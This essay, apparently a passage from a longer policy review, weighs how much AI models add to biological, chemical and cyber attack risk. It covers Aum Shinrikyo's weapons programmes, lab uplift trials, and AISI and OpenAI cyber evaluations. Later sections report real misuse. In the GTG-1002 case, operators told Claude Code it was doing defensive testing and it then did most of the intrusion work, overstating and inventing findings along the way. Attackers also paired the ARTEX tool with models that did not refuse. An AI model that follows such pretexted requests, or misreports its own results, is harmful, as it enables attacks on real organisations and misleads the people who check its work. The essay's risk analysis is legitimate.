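The expected number of successful attacks is a product of three factors:

people able to attack × share of them who are willing × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that one in a million able people is willing and that every attempt succeeds. Among 10,000 able people, there would be 0.01 willing people on average, or about a 1 per cent chance of at least one. Among 10 million, there would be ten on average. Bostrom applies the same logic to nuclear war, writing that if only one in a million of the actors who could launch a first strike would choose to, it wouldn't be so alarming for a handful of actors to have that power. The same proportion becomes frightening if more actors gain the ability, which AI might make possible.

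Applying the general population's rate of willingness to people capable of an attack assumes that ability and willingness are independent, which may well be wrong. People with advanced training have usually spent years on a career and have a lot to lose. If they are ten times less willing than average, the 10 million contain one willing person instead of ten. People who want to kill strangers may also be less patient or careful than others. If only one in ten of them could finish the work, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.1. Both factors of ten are invented, but together they reduce the estimate a hundredfold.

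Skill and willingness to kill could also be positively correlated, because someone who badly wants to kill may acquire the skills or recruit people who have them. If skilled people are instead less willing, a model that helps unskilled people would extend the ability to kill to people who are, on average, more willing to use it than those who already have it. Estimates based on past experience with trained specialists would then understate the future risk.

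### What it helps to stop some of them

Access monitoring can reduce the number of willing people who are also able to attack, though it doesn't make anyone less willing. The table shows the chance that at least one attacker gets through, again assuming that one able person in a million is willing and that every attempt succeeds. It also assumes that people stopped by monitoring don't find help elsewhere.

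| Share of attackers stopped | 10,000 people able | 10 million people able |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 0.5% | 99% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 63% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.01% | 10% |

Stopping half of the attackers halves the risk when 10,000 people are able, but barely changes it when 10 million are.

Bostrom is similarly gloomy and estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The same reasoning can be extended to better screening. In the earlier example with 1,000 willing people, halving their number removed a tenth of the risk. Stopping nine in ten would remove a third of the risk, and stopping 99 in 100 would remove two-thirds. Screening that misses many attackers therefore reduces risk by a much smaller percentage than the percentage of attackers it stops.

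But that estimate concerns weapons that an average person could use. Bostrom makes an exception for a new technology that still requires special equipment or training. For its first few years, the only people able to misuse it might be scientists in one type of laboratory. Screening job applicants there more closely could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk. It would also allow time to prepare other defences. A dangerous AI ability seems closer to this exception while only two or three companies' models have it.

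### Aum Shinrikyo

The best evidence about the motives and competence of such people comes from Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult to a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

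The man in charge of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. His team began with botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, estimate that it produced about 450 tonnes of liquid. Members sprayed this from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including a member who had slipped into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned.

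In 1993 the cult sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighbourhood. It probably had only a vaccine strain, which is far less dangerous than ordinary anthrax. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack two years later.

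The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, from a truck in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died, and an eighth died years later. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen and injured thousands. Although the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, both attacks had fairly practical aims. In Matsumoto the cult targeted three judges it expected to rule against it in a property dispute, and in Tokyo it was trying to disrupt police raids.

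CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview study, on why the cult did better with chemicals than with bacteria. He said someone with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

At least one wealthy organisation, Aum Shinrikyo, has wanted to kill people on a large scale, and it kept trying for years after its biological attacks failed. Researchers disagree about how much those failures show about the difficulty of making biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers that they may be far harder to make than many people claim, because a group with so much money and dedication failed. Asahara, the cult's leader, came to a similar view and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick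 to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is less reassured, because he thinks the cult's mistakes mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and a future group might make fewer of them.

The cult's bungling may have stemmed partly from its beliefs. Members were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles across that would float in space, and some visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. People who believe they have a duty to hasten the apocalypse are probably less suited to careful laboratory work. If that is generally true, the chance of success in the formula is low for the people who are most willing. A capable model might partly make up for this by giving them better advice, if they followed it.

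### Why there are so few other cases

Bostrom writes that al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But it carried out its deadliest attack, on 11 September 2001, with hijacked airliners. A group can want a far more destructive weapon than it can get, so the weapons terrorists have used show only part of what they wanted.

In the 1970s RISE, a group in Chicago, hoped to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally conscious revolutionaries. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* describes the case and adds that such motives are "by no means common among terrorists". Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was Aum's, and the other was the 2001 mailing of anthrax to American news organisations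 and Congress. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he had any.

This list is very short if thousands of people are willing. Few people have had the necessary skills, which explains the absence of large-scale successes but not the scarcity of failed attempts. Aum showed that a group can try without being able to succeed, so thousands of willing people might have left more failed attempts. Either Bostrom's one in a million is too high, or most of the people it counts never attempt something that looks hopeless. If the latter, a model that made the task look feasible could lead to attacks by people who have so far left no trace in the record.

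### Is one person enough?

Sceptics can fairly reply that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should die, but they are reassured that carrying that out would be much harder for one person than for a group. A group usually needs a shared ideology, and very few ideologies call for killing everyone.

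The three motives for destroying humanity that Kallenborn and Ackerman find most plausible are the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, a form of environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and a philosophy concerned only with reducing suffering, which could favour ending all human life. No violent group has openly adopted the last of these. Most people who expect an apocalypse prepare for it rather than try to cause it. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because their ambition has far exceeded their ability.

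That conclusion is about human extinction or the collapse of civilization, and an attack that killed 10,000 people would require much less. The members of a group also don't all have to share its goal. Only about a dozen of Aum's leaders personally carried out its crimes, including the chemical and biological attacks, while ordinary members helped to staff the weapons plants, often probably without knowing what the plants made. If a model could do the work of some of those helpers, two or three committed people might be able to do what used to require an organisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman also name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

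Whether one attacker could cause a catastrophe also depends on the weapon. Living organisms reproduce, and contagious ones spread by themselves, so Kallenborn and Ackerman regard biological weapons as the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own to threaten humanity directly. Sarin doesn't reproduce, so an attack harms only the people reached by the amount released. Aum killed about twenty people with sarin in its two main attacks, despite its wealth. It would take many chemical attacks to match the death toll of one contagious pathogen, so the rarity of willing attackers is a much better protection against chemical weapons.

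### When the motive is money

Bostrom observes that malicious hackers already act from extortion, ideology and curiosity, which are among the motives he imagines for using a nuclear bomb that was easy to make. Some have been willing to shut down a city's vital services for ransom. He thinks far more people are willing to do this than would use a nuclear weapon, because the damage is much smaller.

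If one in a thousand able people would break into computers for profit (also an invented figure), a group of 10,000 would include about ten such criminals, compared with an expected 0.01 mass killers. Each criminal could also attack repeatedly, whereas the formula counts only one attempt per person. The first premise is therefore much easier to accept for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least when the harm is theft or extortion.

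People who attack for money are also easier to discourage. If getting help from a model becomes more expensive or more likely to end in arrest, some will decide the crime is no longer worth it, but the prospect of money will lead others to look for another tool. Even imperfect monitoring can be useful because the losses come from many separate crimes. Stopping half of the criminals would prevent about half of the losses, if those stopped were typical of the rest.

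Ransom gangs have little reason to black out a whole country or shut down its hospitals, since they need victims who can pay. A gang might still do this by accident if its software spread further than it intended. Deliberate attacks on that scale would more likely come from people with motives closer to Aum's, who are much rarer.

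## What models add to biological and chemical weapons

The second premise is that capable models make willing attackers more able to cause mass harm. Because a model can't grow bacteria or mix chemicals, it can help with a biological or chemical weapon only where the attacker lacks knowledge or where good instructions can make up for a lack of practice.

### Where attackers get stuck

An attacker has to choose a pathogen or poison, acquire it or its ingredients, produce enough of it and release it where it will reach people. Lack of information is the main obstacle only at the start.

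| Stage | Main obstacles | What a chatbot could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | Scattered technical information | A lot, by finding and explaining research |
| Acquisition | Materials, and suppliers who check their customers | Some help with planning, but no materials |
| Production | Hands-on skill, equipment, working out why something failed | Disputed |
| Release | Engineering and testing | Some theory, but no practical testing |

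In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that models help substantially with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are physical and differ from one organism to another. She adds that every step has to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the attacker's overall chance is less than 1 per cent, so she expects the odds to stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of the steps.

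The same multiplication can work in the attacker's favour. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 8 per cent, though nobody has shown that models help this evenly. Attackers can also retry many of the steps, as scientists routinely do, so a failure uses up time and materials without ending the attempt. Multiplying the odds of single attempts therefore overstates the difficulty for a patient, well-funded attacker.

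Models may be able to help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, since a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, as Richard Danzig said of Aum Shinrikyo. But there is much less evidence about chemical weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares the trials run with human participants, and most of them concern only biology.

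### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

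A statistician assigned the participants at random. Seventy-six could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. They got no instructions for the tasks, only a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

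The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

Models did seem to help with growing cells. 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with them, compared with 55.3 per cent without. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the first training task into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

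Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that a chatbot makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a test planned beforehand. The estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, no higher than for a single task. This gives no sign that small advantages multiply from one task to the next, although such an effect would be hard to detect with only nine finishers in total.

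### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, far more than did. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. If the true rate with models had been 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 people in the model group would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been practically impossible by chance. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. The team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is more cautious, claiming only some confidence that there was no large effect.

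The trial is weak evidence against a smaller effect. Only about one person in fifteen finished unaided, so if models doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The 95 per cent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Doubling the share of novices who succeed, for example from 5% to 10%, would matter even though 90% would still fail, because the danger comes from the few who succeed.

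The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or spread anything. It was harder in other ways, because the rules barred participants from studying the tasks at home or asking anyone for help, and they had only 156 hours, while a determined attacker might have years. The 5 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of how many real attackers would succeed.

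### Better results on paper

Models make a much bigger difference to tasks that involve no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with chatbots beat experts working without them. That comparison may overstate how well the novices did, because they had plenty of time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

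The novices were not good at using the models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22 per cent for leading experts and 28 per cent for novices with chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives scores of 43.8 per cent for the best model in the test's original study, working by itself, and between 55 and 61 per cent for the latest models. Most novices would have done better by copying the earlier model's answers.

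But an expert wrote those questions and had already picked out the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which facts are relevant or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason high test scores led to so little benefit in their laboratory.

Some developers ask people to plan an attack and have experts score the plans. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, novices using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and novices using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues write that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Two 2024 studies compared in *Threshold Exceedance*, one of them Anthropic's, had found no significant uplift. The difference suggests that the models have improved, but the studies' designs vary so much that it's hard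 to be sure.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already public. Comparing the two models is a sensible way to judge how much releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. The trial can't show how much more either model helps than a search engine, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

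No one has yet published results from a large laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of such trials for its more capable models. Two earlier trials, with eight and ten participants, were too small to be conclusive. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR thinks the next one could be quicker, but developers now release new models every few months, so people will usually have stopped using the models tested by the time a careful trial is finished.

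### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down, such as the feel of a delicate procedure or the look of healthy cells. If novices fail because they lack it, a better chatbot may not help them much. Some people explained the Active Site result this way, while others thought the models of the time weren't good enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looks for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examines the DNA task, which begins with working out which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed at the laboratory work.

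According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces at once and then used the wrong ones. Twenty-seven people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a good part of the failure came from bad advice, which better models can correct.

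Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift in the next trial, but they did not measure uplift, because they checked only the advice and not whether new participants would succeed with it.

#### How long does laboratory skill take to learn?

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity experts lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, they estimate, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but claim that the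 simplest routes to a biological weapon don't require it.

This is the central point, and it is difficult to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would also be a guide. Their other evidence is that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but not that someone could do so alone and in secret, because most of those students had teachers and working laboratories.

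The Active Site trial provides some evidence for both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group did it without a chatbot. Very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. The trial lasted eight weeks of half-days, which is near the bottom of the range that Jia and colleagues give for learning to run a whole procedure, so more people in both groups might have succeeded in a longer trial.

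#### Can a chatbot coach someone?

Participants in the trial sent 23 prompts a day on average, but both the group with models and the internet group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people who had models came to find them less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

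Professional scientists make a similar complaint in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of why scientists avoid AI for laboratory and field work. One participant said that ChatGPT's style makes everything sound completely certain. Others had experiments that took years or used scarce equipment, and didn't want an AI's mistake to ruin them. An attacker with cheap materials and no deadline could tolerate more mistakes than these scientists can.

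Some of these limits look temporary. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, so the models often had to advise without images. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could choose and run specialised biological software for people who lack the expertise. It notes that a model can lower barriers this way without advancing biology. Such agents would take over more of the computer work, where the trial's participants often went wrong, but the attacker would still have to do the manual work.

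People with some training could gain more from models than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials on novices may miss the most worrying users, who are biology graduates with the hands-on skills already but without one or two pieces of specialist knowledge.

### The developers' own thresholds

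AI companies add safeguards before trials are conclusive. In 2025 OpenAI defined "High" capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models could give such help.

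*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes two capability thresholds for models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons and people who already have expertise.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reaches the same findings on CB-1 and CB-2. Opus 5.5 has several of the weaknesses that kept the closely related Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic says these limit the model's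 ability to replace scarce human experts.

These findings are compatible with the Active Site trial because they concern models about a year newer and rest on a different burden of proof. Hong and colleagues report an effect only if they can show one, while a developer following a precautionary policy acts if it can't rule one out. Saying that a company "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities is therefore a weaker claim than saying that any novice has succeeded with it.

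The developers write the thresholds and also decide when their models have crossed them. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers come close to the old wording.

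A company has reasons to understate or overstate its models' dangerous abilities, since admitting to them brings costly safeguards but also advertises a powerful product. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. The company had just discovered that a fault had disabled its biological filters on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, so the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that its models had become more dangerous.

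Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This confirms that models can supply much of the information, but does not show what a novice could do with it.

### How far this is from Bostrom's case

The public evidence falls far short of showing Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people need only a year. In the best laboratory trial, one in twenty novices who used a model completed simplified tasks with a harmless virus, about the same share as those without one. According to their developer, the strongest models still can't replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. But none of these trials tested a team of five working for a year, which could do far more than a lone beginner with 156 hours. The evidence therefore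 doesn't refute the Type-1 case, though nobody has shown that it is close.

A much smaller rise in risk could still be worth preventing. In the earlier example, with 10,000 people able to carry out an attack, the chance of at least one attacker was about 1 per cent. If models multiplied that number of people by 1.4, the chance would rise to about 1.4 per cent. If an attack killed a million people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 4,000 expected deaths. The 1.4 comes from harmless laboratory tasks, and the true figure might be 1, in which case models would add nothing. The other inputs are invented.

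Forecasters expect the increase in danger to be smaller than the increase in laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that models multiplied success by five. This is consistent with how an attack works, since an attacker who solved the laboratory problems with a model's help would still face others. It also means that multiplying laboratory success by 1.4 would probably raise the risk of an outbreak by much less than 40 per cent.

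Expected deaths in the hundreds or thousands could justify a good deal of inconvenience for the few people who ask a chatbot for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but they are a much weaker reason to identify and record everyone who uses a chatbot. Even the case for inconveniencing those few people depends on models newer than those in the Active Site trial, because that trial's results are compatible with no uplift. A laboratory trial of 2026 models that includes people with some biological training would do the most to strengthen or weaken that case.

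## What models add to cyberattacks

An attacker can do almost all of a cyberattack by reading and typing, which models do well, whereas making a biological weapon requires physical work. This makes the second premise easier to test for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Researchers can give a model a simulated network and a target, then count how many steps of the attack it completes without help.

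### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such simulation, called "The Last Ones". The model starts inside a small company's network, as if it had already broken in, and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

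A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in factories and power stations.

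These simulated networks have no security staff and lack much of the protective software that real companies use, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks cannot measure how much better the next model is.

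### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sorts its models' cyber abilities into levels that determine which safeguards it requires. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High-level model as one that can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

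- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a complete, novel cyberattack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A High model may still be an assistant to a skilled person, whereas a Critical model can do without one.

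OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, citing its results in several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

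Irregular, an outside evaluator, was slightly less impressed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Perhaps the two companies define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts gave the model better tools. Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent against 51. A company with alert security staff would still have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

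### A network with no planted way in

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder test, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The designers planted no route for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

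In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 43 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

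AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. One important Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no passwords. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

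The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

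None of these tests measured uplift directly, because AISI didn't compare human attackers with and without a model. But we can still infer a lot about uplift from the results. A professional who could finish "The Last Ones" in 20 hours saves half a week's work by delegating it to a model. Someone who could never have finished it alone gains the ability to do so, if they can get into the network and persuade the model to help.

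### What criminals and spies have done

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped him break in, choose which data to take and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned his accounts when it discovered the operation, but he had already stolen the data.

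The following month Anthropic detected an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators told Claude Code that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, so it isn't an example of misuse by a non-state actor.

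GTG-1002 is still relevant to what criminals could do, because the group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly free. Having a model coordinate them at high volume was new. One obstacle was that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them.

The best-documented criminal cases of 2026 involve ARTEX, the free tool that CrowdStrike linked to the raids on South Korean financial firms. ARTEX is a program for testing network security. It has no model of its own, but users can connect it to almost any model, which then plans and carries out the attack. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at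 ‘machine speed’*). The fastest attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four sets of attacks:

| Attackers | Victims | State links |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean gang (seven suspects arrested) | Over 90 organisations, about 8.2 million records stolen | None reported |
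| Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks, data of about 67,000 people exposed | None reported |
| Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations in 14 countries targeted, at least nine breached | Chinese espionage group |
| Storm-0940 | Over 2,250 customers of the software firm ConnectWise targeted, at least 162 breached | Aligned with China |

Vapor Panda broke into roughly one in twenty of its targets, and Storm-0940 into about one in fourteen. An attacker can tolerate such low success rates if each attempt costs little money and needs hardly any attention, but someone who has to work through each network by hand would lose too much time to failed attempts.

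Many of the victims were easy targets. The South Korean financial institutions lacked basic protections such as a second check at login, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. A competent human might well have broken into them without AI. Nobody has shown how many of its 90 victims the South Korean gang would have reached without AI, so how much AI helped is unknown.

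Woodward and Rogoyski concluded from earlier campaigns that AI lets attackers exploit existing security gaps on a larger scale but doesn't yet get them into well-secured systems. The ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks fit this pattern. Zero Energy is a reason to doubt that the pattern will last, because the models found their own way through a network that professionals had tried to secure.

The number of AI-assisted attacks also seems to be rising quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may be due to victims looking harder for signs of AI after the publicity about ARTEX. Even so, the evidence for the second premise is much stronger here than in biology. Criminals with little expertise have already used models to attack real organisations,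 while nobody has shown that a model has helped a novice to make a biological weapon.

The cases support the third premise, that monitoring stops attackers, less strongly. Anthropic caught the extortionist and the spies because they were using a model it hosted, but it caught the extortionist too late for the victims. Much of what is publicly known about the ARTEX cases comes from police and security companies. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and showed no sign of refusing requests presented as security testing.

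### Why cyberattacks need a different argument

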